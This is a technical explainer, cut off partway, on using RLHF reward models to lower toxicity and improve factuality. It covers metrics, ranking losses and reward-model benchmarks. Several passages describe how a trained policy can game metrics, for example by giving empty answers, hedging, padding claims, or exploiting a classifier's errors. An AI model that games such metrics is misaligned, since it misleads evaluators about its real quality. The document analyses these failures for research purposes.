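# Using a reward model trained on ranked responses to make a language model less toxic and more factual

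## What is being changed, and how toxicity, factuality and coherence are measured

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes how a language model responds after it has learned to produce text. People rank several of the model's responses to the same prompt, a second network learns to predict those rankings, and an algorithm then adjusts the language model to make responses with a high predicted rank more likely. Developers use RLHF for many purposes, including reducing rude or hateful text and false claims. Showing that it worked requires measuring toxicity or factuality and checking that the model still writes readable, relevant text.

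### The model as a probability distribution

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For any sequence it returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary: how likely that token is to come next. The probability of a whole response follows by multiplication. If *x* is the prompt and *y* is a response of *T* tokens, then

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

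Suppose that after the words "The capital of France is" a model gives probability 0.9 to "Paris", and then 0.8 to a full stop. The response "Paris." then has probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. To generate text, a program randomly draws one token from the model's distribution over next tokens, appends it and repeats, so the same prompt can produce different responses.

Reinforcement learning researchers call this distribution over responses a policy. RLHF changes the policy by updating the network's weights, which changes the token probabilities. This makes some responses more likely and others less likely, without editing any sentences or consulting a list of facts.

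Pretraining, the first stage of training, sets the model's weights so that it gives high probability to the next token across a very large body of text. This objective doesn't measure whether the text is polite or correct. If an insult is common in a certain context, the best predictor gives it the probability with which it occurs there. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, found a significant amount of offensive text in the web pages used to train GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the problem as a mismatch between two objectives, predicting the next token of a web page and following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

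A language model that fits its training text well will reproduce popular falsehoods. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models would generate other falsehoods even if the training text contained no errors. They turn generation into a classification problem by labeling a statement valid if the model's probability for it exceeds a threshold. This classifier will mislabel some share of an even mix of true statements and plausible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's rate of generated errors is at least roughly twice that share, provided that plausible errors far outnumber true statements and the model is reasonably well calibrated. For example, no pattern connects a name to a birthday, so if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, the pretrained model can be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays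 wrong.

A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no such errors, but it would predict ordinary text very badly, so pretraining steers models away from this behavior. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had already traced the difficulty to using the same network both to predict text and to generate it, since the qualities that make a good predictor are not the ones we want in a generator.

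The usual remedy follows the method Ouyang and colleagues used to build OpenAI's InstructGPT models. They hired about 40 contractors to write example responses, then trained GPT-3, a pretrained model, to imitate them. This step is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). For each prompt in a larger set, the contractors ranked between four and nine model responses. The researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single score. Its loss function trains it to give the preferred response in each pair a higher score. Finally, they trained the SFT model further with reinforcement learning. The algorithm sampled responses from the model, scored them with the reward model and made high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original SFT model.

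### Toxicity

Most of the literature measures toxicity with prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and an automatic classifier. To make the prompts, Gehman and colleagues took 100,000 sentences from English web text, 25,000 from each of four bands of toxicity, and cut each sentence in half. The first half is the prompt, and the model supplies the rest. About 22,000 of the prompts are themselves toxic. The others matter more for judging a model because an ordinary user might type them.

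The classifier is Perspective API, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw has offered free since 2017. It scores a piece of text from 0 to 1. Gehman and colleagues report that Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make others leave the conversation.

A model may produce ten harmless continuations of a prompt and then a vile one, so Gehman and colleagues drew 25 continuations of each prompt and kept the worst. Write *t*(*c*) for the classifier's score of a continuation *c*, *P* for the set of prompts and *k* for the number of continuations per prompt. Expected maximum toxicity is then

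$$\text{EMT} = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} \; \max_{1 \le i \le k} \; t(c_{p,i})$$

If five continuations of one prompt score 0.02, 0.04, 0.71, 0.05 and 0.03, the prompt contributes the highest score, 0.71, rather than the average, 0.17. A second metric, toxicity probability, is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores 0.5 or higher.

Both numbers depend on how many continuations are drawn. If each continuation has an independent 3% chance of reaching 0.5, the chance that at least one does is 53% with 25 draws and 26% with 10. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), a multilingual benchmark with the same two measures, draws 10, so its figures are not directly comparable with those of Gehman and colleagues, who draw 25. It also uses different prompts and longer responses.

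An empty continuation scores very well on toxicity because it contains nothing for the classifier to flag, and an evasive or garbled one contains little. Ouyang and colleagues met a mild form of this problem. Their least toxic model also produced the text that followed on worst from the prompt, and they suspected it was giving very short or degenerate responses. A long response can also score well despite containing toxic text. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of its input, so it would miss an insult in the fourth paragraph of a long answer unless the researcher split the text.

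Researchers disagree about what a toxicity score of 0.5 means. Gehman and colleagues treat it as a probability, because Jigsaw calibrated the classifier. Hartmann and colleagues reply that Jigsaw calibrated it on a set that was half toxic and half not, unlike any real body of text. By Bayes' rule, if only 2% of a model's outputs are toxic, an output that scores 0.9 on a classifier calibrated this way has about a 16% chance of being toxic. This objection weakens absolute toxicity rates more than it weakens comparisons between two models on the same prompts.

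They still carry the classifier's biases. Perspective overrates the toxicity of text that is in African-American English or only mentions a minority identity, and it misses hatred that depends on background knowledge. It is also somewhat less reliable on model-generated text. Its scores correlated with Gehman and colleagues' own judgements at 0.83 on human-written documents and at 0.65 on text from GPT-2.

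Scores from different years are not comparable either, because Jigsaw retrained the classifier without assigning version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues describe an experiment in which other researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version. Around 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 moved the other way. The same rescoring changed the order of 37 models on a public toxicity leaderboard.

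The service is now closing. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day, and Jigsaw stopped taking new usage requests in February 2026. In October 2026, then, researchers who already have access can still score text, and newcomers cannot. Jigsaw offers no migration support, and no agreed successor exists. Hartmann and colleagues go through the candidates:

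- Detoxify, the most used open alternative, learned from Jigsaw's own competition data and so takes over Jigsaw's notion of toxicity. It covers seven languages, against Perspective's eighteen.
- OpenAI's moderation endpoint is free, but OpenAI can change the model behind it without changing its name, which is the old problem again.
- Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, whose weights anyone can download, read a written policy as part of their input. The definition of toxicity then rests with whoever writes that policy.

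They recommend using human labels where possible, or calibrated open-weight classifiers reported alongside them. They have also archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million text snippets, so that old results keep a fixed reference point. They also warn that when the same classifier supplies the training signal and the final grade, its mistakes go undetected, because a policy that has learned them scores well. This warning applies directly to reward models.

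### Factuality

TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is a set of 817 questions written to draw out popular falsehoods. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues call such answers imitative falsehoods, meaning false statements that are likely under the training distribution. At the time, larger models did worse than smaller ones. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a January 2025 post by the benchmark's creators, reports that this trend has since disappeared and that the highest scorers are now often the most capable models overall.

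In the free-answer form, the model writes a sentence, and a person, or another model trained on people's judgements, marks it as true or false. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that replied "No comment" to all 817 questions would be perfectly truthful. Lin and colleagues therefore also rate whether an answer is informative, and the figure to look for is the share of answers that are both truthful and informative.

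The multiple-choice form takes less work to score because it needs no judge. The original version computes the probability the model gives to each reference answer and measures what share goes to the true ones. Later users often showed the model all the options and asked it to pick one. Several of the wrong options paraphrase one another, so a model can rule out the ones that look alike without knowing the answer. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6% without seeing the question.

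The benchmark's creators responded with a version that pairs one true answer with one false one. They found that nearly all models did better on the new version than on the old, which suggests that earlier models had not been exploiting the flaw. But surface features still help distinguish true answers from false ones in the new version. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) gave a logistic regression six surface features of each answer, such as its length and its number of negations and hedges, without the question. It identified true answers with 68.9% accuracy, where chance is 50%. According to the paper's project page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones.

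Part of this is to be expected, since the right reply to a question about a myth is often "no". It still matters for RLHF, because training on rankings can change a model's tone. A policy that has become more likely to hedge or to open with "No" could score higher on the two-choice version without knowing the facts any better. Namjoo and colleagues offer a cleaned set of 476 pairs, on which the six features do barely better than chance. The 14 tested models keep largely the same order on this set, so the flaw has probably not overturned past comparisons among them. Where a study reports both forms, the free-answer result deserves more weight, because *Truth Knows No Language* (2025) found that a model judge's ratings track human judgement more closely than multiple-choice scores do.

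A different test applies when the prompt contains the facts, as in summarising a document. Ouyang and colleagues asked their contractors to mark each such response for closed-domain hallucination, meaning information that does not appear in the input. Contractors can check this without an outside source, and a summary that copies the document's first sentence passes.

Neither test suits a long answer, which usually mixes true and false claims. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) breaks a response into atomic facts, which are claims that each carry one piece of information, and checks each one against Wikipedia. The response's factual precision is the share of claims that Wikipedia supports, so a biography with 9 of its 12 claims supported scores 9/12 = 0.75. FActScore averages this score over the prompts that the model doesn't refuse. It counts every claim equally, whether it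 concerns a person's profession or a minor award. It also ignores what the response omits, so a response of one true sentence scores 1.

Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, changed two things. Their method, VeriScore, extracts only claims that one could in principle verify, so advice, opinion and fiction drop out, and it checks them against Google Search. It also combines precision with a measure of how much the response contains. For a response with *S* supported claims out of *C*,

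$$P = \frac{S}{C}, \qquad R = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where *K* is the median number of claims that models produce for that kind of prompt. A response with no supported claims scores 0. With *K* set to 15, three invented responses come out as follows.

| Response | Claims | Supported | Precision | Recall | F1@15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The biography above | 12 | 9 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
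| One true sentence | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| A padded biography | 30 | 15 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

F1@K keeps a response from scoring well with a single safe sentence. However, it can give a response with 15 unsupported claims the same score as one with 3, so a policy rewarded on F1@K alone could learn to write long responses that add claims whether or not they are supported. Readers therefore need to see both the precision and the number of claims.

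"Unsupported" is also a weaker label than "false". When Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims against search results, the results supported 55% of the claims and contradicted under 3%. The results were inconclusive for the rest, often because the claim was too vague or no page mentioned it. Such studies calculate the hallucination rate as one minus precision, so it mostly reflects claims that people could neither confirm nor refute.

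### Coherence

Perplexity is the cheapest measure of whether text reads like text. A scoring model *q* runs over the *T* tokens of a passage, and one takes the average of the negative log probabilities and exponentiates it:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log q(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\right)$$

If every token has probability 1/4, the perplexity is 4. Lower values mean more predictable text.

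Researchers use perplexity in two ways that are easy to confuse. They can run the updated policy over human-written text, where a rise means the policy has become worse at predicting ordinary writing. Or they can run a separate model over the policy's own responses, where a low value is taken as a sign of fluency. A policy that gave the same bland sentence in response to every prompt would do very well on the second measure and very badly on the first. Repetition also lowers perplexity, because each repeat makes the next one easier to predict. Neither number measures whether the response is relevant to the question, unless the prompt itself makes a relevant answer more probable.

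People can judge relevance directly. On RealToxicityPrompts, Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rate toxicity, overall preference and continuity, which is how well the text follows on from the prompt. Continuity ratings identify empty or garbled responses that a toxicity score misses, but a toxic continuation of a toxic prompt may still get the highest continuity rating, so neither rating is much use without the other.

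The broadest measure is the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's response to a baseline's, with a tie usually counting as half. Two equally good models would each score 50%. The judge may be a person or another language model. A win rate is hard to interpret unless the baseline is named, because a weak baseline raises any model's win rate. Human judges also disagree with one another; Ouyang and colleagues' contractors chose the same response about 73% of the time.

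Each choice behind a win rate combines fluency, tone, length and accuracy, and judges can reward only what they notice. They may prefer a confident false answer to a hesitant true one if nobody looks the claim up. The reward model learns from the same kind of choice, so a rising win rate with the same judges shows mainly that the model has learned to produce responses they prefer. Ouyang and colleagues partly guarded against this by also collecting judgments from contractors who had supplied none of the training data.

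## Turning ranked responses into a reward score

Reinforcement learning needs a numeric score for each response, but a ranking gives only their order. A reward model trained on the rankings supplies the score. This score discourages toxicity or false claims only if the rankers placed responses with those faults lower, which depends on who the rankers were and what instructions they had.

### Collecting the rankings

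Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings on 33,000 prompts, most of which customers had typed into a test interface for OpenAI's models. For each response, a contractor gave an overall rating from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it denigrated a protected class or gave harmful advice. The contractor then ordered the responses from best to worst, with ties allowed. Ranking takes less effort than comparing each pair separately, because one ordering of nine responses provides 36 pairwise comparisons.

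When contractors ranked responses to train InstructGPT's reward model, the researchers told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. The reward model therefore learned from rankings in which a more helpful response could rank above a more truthful or less offensive one. For the final evaluations, the researchers told contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Doing the same in training would have required deciding when the model should refuse a request, which the researchers left to later work.

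Different instructions can reverse the ranking of the same responses. When contractors ranked continuations of prompts from RealToxicityPrompts for evaluation, the researchers told them to give toxicity more weight than continuity if all the continuations were plausible.

The contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had chosen randomly between two responses. OpenAI had selected them partly for agreeing with its researchers, which might have raised this figure, but a separate group that hadn't taken the screening test agreed slightly more often, 77.3% of the time. To save money, only one contractor labeled most comparisons, so the training data usually don't show which choices other people would have disputed.

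Anthropic instead had crowdworkers chat with a model that offered two responses at each turn (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). In the helpfulness task, workers asked for help with any text-based job and picked the more helpful and honest response. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke toxic language or get help with something like a bank robbery, and they picked the more harmful response, so the other response counted as the preferred one in training. The first round produced 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. Workers also marked how strongly they preferred a response. The researchers discarded the weakest preferences and gave the rest equal weight.

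Bai and colleagues mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers on only about 63% of comparisons. In the harmlessness task, each conversation continued from the more harmful response. This explored bad behavior thoroughly but was probably a poor way to teach good behavior, so the researchers advise others to have workers choose the better response instead.

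Errors in the preference labels carry through to the policy. *CleanRM* (2026) compares a reward model trained directly on noisy labels with ones trained using methods that correct for the noise. It then uses each reward model to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the policy's safety score was 0.665 without correction and between 0.689 and 0.727 with three existing correction methods. CleanRM's method gave the highest scores. On another benchmark, FFT, it raised the score by 79.5%, although the uncorrected score was only 0.287.

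### Rankings made by a model

A language model can rank responses in place of people. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, developers write a list of principles in plain language. A model reads a prompt, two responses and one principle, such as "choose the less harmful response", and answers "A" or "B". The probabilities it gives the two letters, rescaled to sum to 1, become the labels. For example, if it gives 0.6 to A and 0.2 to B, A's label is 0.75. Anthropic used these labels for harmlessness and kept human comparisons for helpfulness. Training on preferences that a model supplies is generally called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

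This method is cheap, and a developer who changes a principle can relabel the whole dataset without hiring anyone. A principle can also target a single fault, such as insults. However, the labels reproduce the ranking model's errors. A model can't reliably rank two answers by accuracy if it hasn't learned the relevant facts, which is one reason some researchers compute factuality rankings with fact-checking systems instead.

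The order of the responses also affects model judges. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, found that human annotators preferred the second response 5.1 percentage points more often than the first. They cite earlier work that put the position bias of GPT-4 and Claude judges between 25% and 75%. To reduce this bias, researchers usually shuffle the order or average the verdicts over several orders.

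### From a ranking to a loss

The usual way to turn comparisons into scores comes from Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. Give each response a positive strength *s*, and assume that people choose between two responses in proportion to their strengths. If A has strength 3 and B has strength 1, people choose A 75% of the time. A network's output can be any real number, so let the score *r* be the logarithm of the strength, which makes *s* equal to *e* raised to the power *r*. The probability that a person prefers A is then

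$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{s_A}{s_A + s_B} = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Put another way, the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that a person prefers the first response.

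The model predicts every choice from a single score per response. But people might prefer A to B because A is politer, B to C because B is more accurate, and C to A because C is shorter. No set of scores can reproduce that cycle, and the best fit gives all three responses the same score.

To build the network, Ouyang and colleagues took a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 and replaced its final layer, which produces token probabilities, with a layer that returns one number. They also tried a 175-billion-parameter reward model, but its training was less stable. Training looks for weights that make the recorded choices probable. For a pair in which people preferred response *w* to response *l*, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of that choice:

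$$\ell(w, l) = -\log \sigma(r_w - r_l) = \log\left(1 + e^{\,r_l - r_w}\right)$$

The loss is close to 0 when the preferred response already scores much higher, and it grows almost linearly with the score gap when the order is wrong. With a graded label of *q* for A, the loss averages the losses for the two possible choices, weighted by *q* for A and 1 − *q* for the other response. It is smallest when the predicted probability that A is preferred equals *q*, so a label of 0.75 pulls the score difference toward log 3, or about 1.10.

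A ranking of *K* responses contains *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. If *y*₁ is the best response and *y*ₖ the worst, InstructGPT's loss for the prompt is the average over all pairs:

$$L_{\text{pair}} = \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} -\log \sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

Averaging over each prompt's pairs keeps a prompt with nine responses from counting six times as much as a prompt with four. Ouyang and colleagues dropped tied pairs.

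They first tried shuffling the pairs from all prompts into one large dataset, but the reward model overfitted in a single pass, becoming worse at predicting new comparisons as it fitted the training ones. Each response appears in *K* − 1 pairs, so with nine responses the same text could contribute to eight separate updates. Keeping all of a prompt's pairs in one batch solved this, because they then contribute to the same update. It also saves computation, because the network scores each of the nine responses only once and the 36 differences follow by subtraction. Each batch held 64 prompts, or up to 2,304 comparisons.

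The Plackett-Luce model, named after the statistician Robin Plackett and the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, gives a loss for the whole ranking at once. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which a person picks the best response from the full set, then the best of those that remain, and so on. Each choice follows the same rule of proportional strength:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K) = \prod_{i=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{r_j}}$$

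The loss is again the negative logarithm of the ranking's probability. With two responses, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. With more, the probability that one response ranks above another still matches the Bradley-Terry formula, so both losses estimate the same scores. The pairwise loss treats the pairs as independent, although any ranking with A above B and B above C must also have A above C. Plackett-Luce avoids this double counting, but it assumes that people rank from the top down, and a contractor may instead start by setting aside the worst response.

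### An example with three responses

Suppose a contractor ranks response A above B and B above C, and the reward model gives them scores of 1.2, 0.4 and −0.6. The scores are already in the right order, but the model still assigns some probability to other orders.

| Recorded choice | Score difference | Predicted probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.8 | 0.690 | 0.371 |
| A over C | 1.8 | 0.858 | 0.153 |
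| B over C | 1.0 | 0.731 | 0.313 |

The pairwise loss is the mean of the last column, 0.279. Under Plackett-Luce, the probability of picking A first from all three is 0.619, and the probability of then picking B over C is 0.731. Their product is 0.453, and the loss is its negative logarithm, 0.792. This is larger than the pairwise loss mainly because it is a sum over two choices instead of an average over three pairs.

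The gradient is how fast the loss changes as each score rises. If the model gives probability *p* to the preferred response ranking higher in a pair, the gradient is −(1 − *p*) for the preferred response and +(1 − *p*) for the other. Combining the pairs gives the following gradients.

| Response | Score | Pairwise gradient | Plackett-Luce gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | −0.151 | −0.381 |
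| B | 0.4 | +0.014 | +0.009 |
| C | −0.6 | +0.137 | +0.371 |

Training moves each score against its gradient, so A's score rises and C's falls. B's score also falls slightly. The model assigns a lower probability to A beating B than to B beating C, so the first comparison lowers B's score a little more than the second raises it.

Pairs scored in the wrong order produce larger corrections. If A had scored 0.4 and B 1.2, the loss for that pair would be 1.171 instead of 0.371, and the push on each score would be 0.690 instead of 0.310. These corrections change the network's weights, which it uses to score every response. If contractors often rank responses lower for containing insults, the corrections can also lower the scores of insulting responses that no contractor has seen.

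### Why only score differences matter

Adding 10 to every score in the example would leave the differences, the probabilities and the loss unchanged, so a score of zero has no meaning of its own. Ouyang and colleagues added a constant to the scores so that the contractors' example responses averaged 0.

Adding a single constant to every score doesn't make scores comparable between prompts. Contractors compare only responses to the same prompt, so the loss would stay the same if every response to one prompt gained 5 points and every response to another lost 5. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues warn that such a score can be interpreted only by comparing it with the scores of other responses to the same prompt. Their best reward model gave scores from −33.5 to 2.65 on one benchmark. A high score is therefore only limited evidence that a response isn't toxic. If all four responses to a prompt are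 insulting, one of them still ranks first, and training raises its score relative to the others.

Unlike the zero point, the size of the differences between scores carries information, because doubling every score changes the predicted probabilities. The training data therefore partly determine the scale. A small difference between two responses fits best when people often disagree about which is better. If they always choose the same one, a larger difference always lowers the loss, so the scores keep moving apart until training stops.

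Bai and colleagues tested whether differences in reward score matched people's choices. Their reward model for helpfulness was well calibrated: when it predicted a 73% chance that people would prefer a response, they chose it about 73% of the time. A model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness was slightly underconfident. Accuracy also fell when both responses had high scores, so the reward model separates responses less reliably as the policy improves.

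### How well the score predicts human choices

The basic test of a reward model is its accuracy on comparisons it hasn't seen. Ouyang and colleagues divided their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 72.4% of choices by contractors in the training groups and 69.6% by those in the group left out. This small drop suggests that the models had learned preferences the contractors shared. It is weaker evidence that they would be as accurate for the general public, since all five groups came from the same pool of about 40 contractors.

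An accuracy of 72.4% may be closer to the maximum than it looks, because people don't always agree and no model can predict every choice. If contractors chose independently and agreed 72.6% of the time, a model that always picked the more popular response would be right between 73% and 84% of the time. Its accuracy would be lowest if contractors were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and highest if the level of agreement were the same on every pair.

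Developers could skip the reward model and train the language model to imitate the best response in each ranking. Askell, Bai and colleagues compared the two approaches in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), using models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. One version learned to imitate the better response in each pair, and they measured its preferences by the average log probability it gave each response. The other learned to score responses using the same pairwise loss as InstructGPT.

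The score did much better than imitation on tasks where quality comes in degrees, including one with 64,000 training pairs of summaries that people had ranked. The two performed about equally on tasks with right and wrong answers, such as judging whether code passed its tests. Askell and colleagues suggest that imitation has to either use only the best examples, which leaves little data, or copy many mediocre ones. They also note that their models had already trained on a lot of Python code, which made imitation unusually strong on the coding task.

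Rudeness comes in degrees, so a learned score should suit it. The truth of a single claim looks more like the right-or-wrong tasks, where scoring added little. The accuracy of a long answer with some true and some false claims is also a matter of degree. These predictions extrapolate from the results of Askell and colleagues, who tested neither toxicity nor factuality rankings in this comparison.

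Rankings show which response is better but not by how much. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues collected ratings instead. At least three annotators rated each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and they trained the reward model to predict these ratings. The scores have the same meaning for every prompt, so a 4 for helpfulness always means the response is perfectly helpful.

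Wang, Bukharin and colleagues then compared ratings with preferences on the same responses. Annotators marked which response was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. When two responses had equal helpfulness ratings, annotators still preferred one of them 45.5% of the time. The researchers trained 70-billion-parameter reward models on each kind of data and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons with known answers.

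| Training method | RewardBench accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Preferences, ordinary pairwise loss | 91.5 |
| Preferences, loss multiplied by strength of preference | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then preferences weighted by strength | 93.7 |

Ratings and preferences performed about equally once the loss used the strength of each preference. The ordinary pairwise loss ignores strength, and InstructGPT's rankings gave the loss no direct measure of it. Using ratings first and then preferences gave the best result in the table, which suggests that each contained information the other lacked.

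These results depended on heavy filtering. Agreement on the raw preferences was 0.489, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.878 after the researchers kept the three most similar labels for each pair and removed pairs on which annotators still disagreed. The filtering made the labels more reliable but also removed the pairs for which people's preferences would be hardest to predict with a reward model.

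### Testing factuality and safety separately

A reward model's average accuracy may not reveal that it recognizes harmful requests well but false claims badly. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports separate scores for six domains, including factuality and safety. In most domains, the reward model must give its highest score to the one correct response out of four, so choosing at random would get 25%. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench.

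The factuality domain has 475 prompts. The researchers collected wrong answers from ordinary model errors and by telling models to insert subtle mistakes. Two language models then judged each answer independently, and the researchers kept only the answers on which both agreed. This is a weaker check than looking up every claim, because both models may make the same factual error.

The safety domain uses 450 prompts to test whether the reward model scores a refusal higher than compliance when refusing is appropriate. Each item has one response that refuses and three that comply, so a reward model that always scored refusals higher would do well. The test also doesn't directly measure sensitivity to rude or hateful language.

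| Reward model or judge | Average | Factuality | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 84.6 | 96.7 |
| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b | 82.1 | 87.2 | 91.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5 | 75.5 | 88.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.7 | 67.4 | 90.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 76.5 | 82.7 | 89.5 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 76.5 | 74.1 | 96.4 |

All 21 leading models that Malik and colleagues list scored higher on safety than on factuality. The last two models in the list have the same average score, but one is better at factuality and the other at safety. Training data explain some of these differences. When the researchers trained their own reward models, one public preference dataset helped more with safety and another helped more with factuality. Combining the two datasets gave the best average score.

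Further training can also improve the average while damaging one domain. *VERA* (2026) adapted language models that act as judges, using general preference data with no specific safety objective. On RewardBench 2, the 8-billion-parameter judge's safety accuracy fell from 81.43% to 50.36%, although scores in the other five domains rose. The 14-billion-parameter judge's safety accuracy fell from 81.09% to 57.29%.

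High safety accuracy may also depend on the exact wording of the test. *Reward Auditor* (2025) tested reward models on altered inputs and found them generally fragile on safety questions. This weakness was more apparent on RewardBench 2 than on an older benchmark.

Newer benchmarks don't always keep factuality separate. *RM-OPD* (2026) tests reward models on eight public collections, including RewardBench 2, but groups the results under mathematics, code and safety. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses longer responses, and its preferred answers average about 3,200 tokens. The best of more than 20 reward models scored 74.9%. For most of the prompts, one language model wrote the grading criteria and scored the answers, and another checked the resulting preferences.

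Huang and colleagues also inserted a single factual or safety error at different points in responses of different lengths. Whether a reward model detected the error depended on its position. Response length also affected detection by reward models that write a verdict as text, but had much less effect on those that return a number directly. A reward model could therefore lower the score for a false claim in one paragraph but miss the same claim in another.

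Benchmarks labeled by a model can also favor reward models that learned from that model. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues compared their best reward model with a competitor whose training data included GPT-4's judgments. The two scored within 2.2 points on three sets of difficult chat comparisons that people had labeled, but the competitor led by 10.8 to 19.2 points on three sets that GPT-4 had labeled.

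Benchmark accuracy predicts how well a reward model performs in some uses better than in others. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses to each prompt, without further training the language model. The average quality of the chosen responses had a correlation of 0.87 with the reward models' RewardBench 2 scores. Factuality had the strongest correlation of the benchmark's six domains.

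They also used 17 reward models to train policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm behind InstructGPT. A good benchmark score is necessary for successful training but doesn't guarantee it. Low scores somewhat predicted poor results, but reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Some high-scoring reward models produced poor policies, especially when the reward model and the policy had started from different base models.

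### What one number leaves out

Suppose response X is accurate but ends with an insult, Y is polite but gives a wrong date, and Z is both polite and accurate. A contractor ranks them Z, Y, X. Training with the pairwise loss lowers X's score, but the ranking doesn't show that the insult was the reason. X might also have been the longest response or the only one with a list. InstructGPT's contractors also answered separate questions about several faults in each response, but the reward model's loss used only the ranking.

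Thousands of rankings can partly make up for this. If insults lower a response's rank across many prompts, lengths and styles, they become a better predictor than any of the features that sometimes accompany them. The network can then learn that both insults and false claims are bad. It still has to express both in one score, which fixes how much of one fault offsets the other. In a simplified case, the score might be

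$$r = -a \cdot (\text{insults}) - b \cdot (\text{false claims})$$

The contractor who ranked Y above X treated one insult as worse than one false claim, so *a* must be larger than *b* to reproduce that choice. A policy trained on this score gains reward by removing an insult even if it adds a false claim. A developer who later wants false claims to count for more can't adjust *b* separately, because the network returns only *r*.

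The balance also differs between datasets. In *HelpSteer2*, helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.94 with correctness, 0.50 with coherence and 0.06 with verbosity. A single helpfulness score from that dataset would mostly track correctness as the annotators perceived it, and they may have missed errors they didn't check for. The dataset has no toxicity rating, and its annotators had instructions to flag unsafe content.

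Bai and colleagues found a sharper conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Reward models trained mainly on one quality did much worse than chance on the other, usually giving the higher score to the response people had judged worse. Training on both sets of comparisons largely fixed this, and larger reward models performed better on the mixture.

The same researchers tested their largest reward model on separate comparisons of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. It chose correctly 86% of the time, compared with an average of 75% for people in another group's study. Its three most confident mistakes all involved honesty. In the worst case, it scored a polished explanation of US presidential elections that gave incorrect numbers of electors much higher than a reply that admitted ignorance. The incorrect reply was more detailed and looked more helpful, and the single score weighted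 those qualities more heavily than accuracy. Developers who want to choose the weights themselves can train separate reward models for toxicity and factuality and combine their scores.

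## Using the reward to update the language model

The last stage of RLHF uses the reward model's scores to adjust the policy's weights. Networks normally learn by following a loss backward through every calculation that produced it. RLHF can't do this directly, because a program randomly samples tokens from the policy's output before the reward model scores them.

### Why the gradient stops at sampled text

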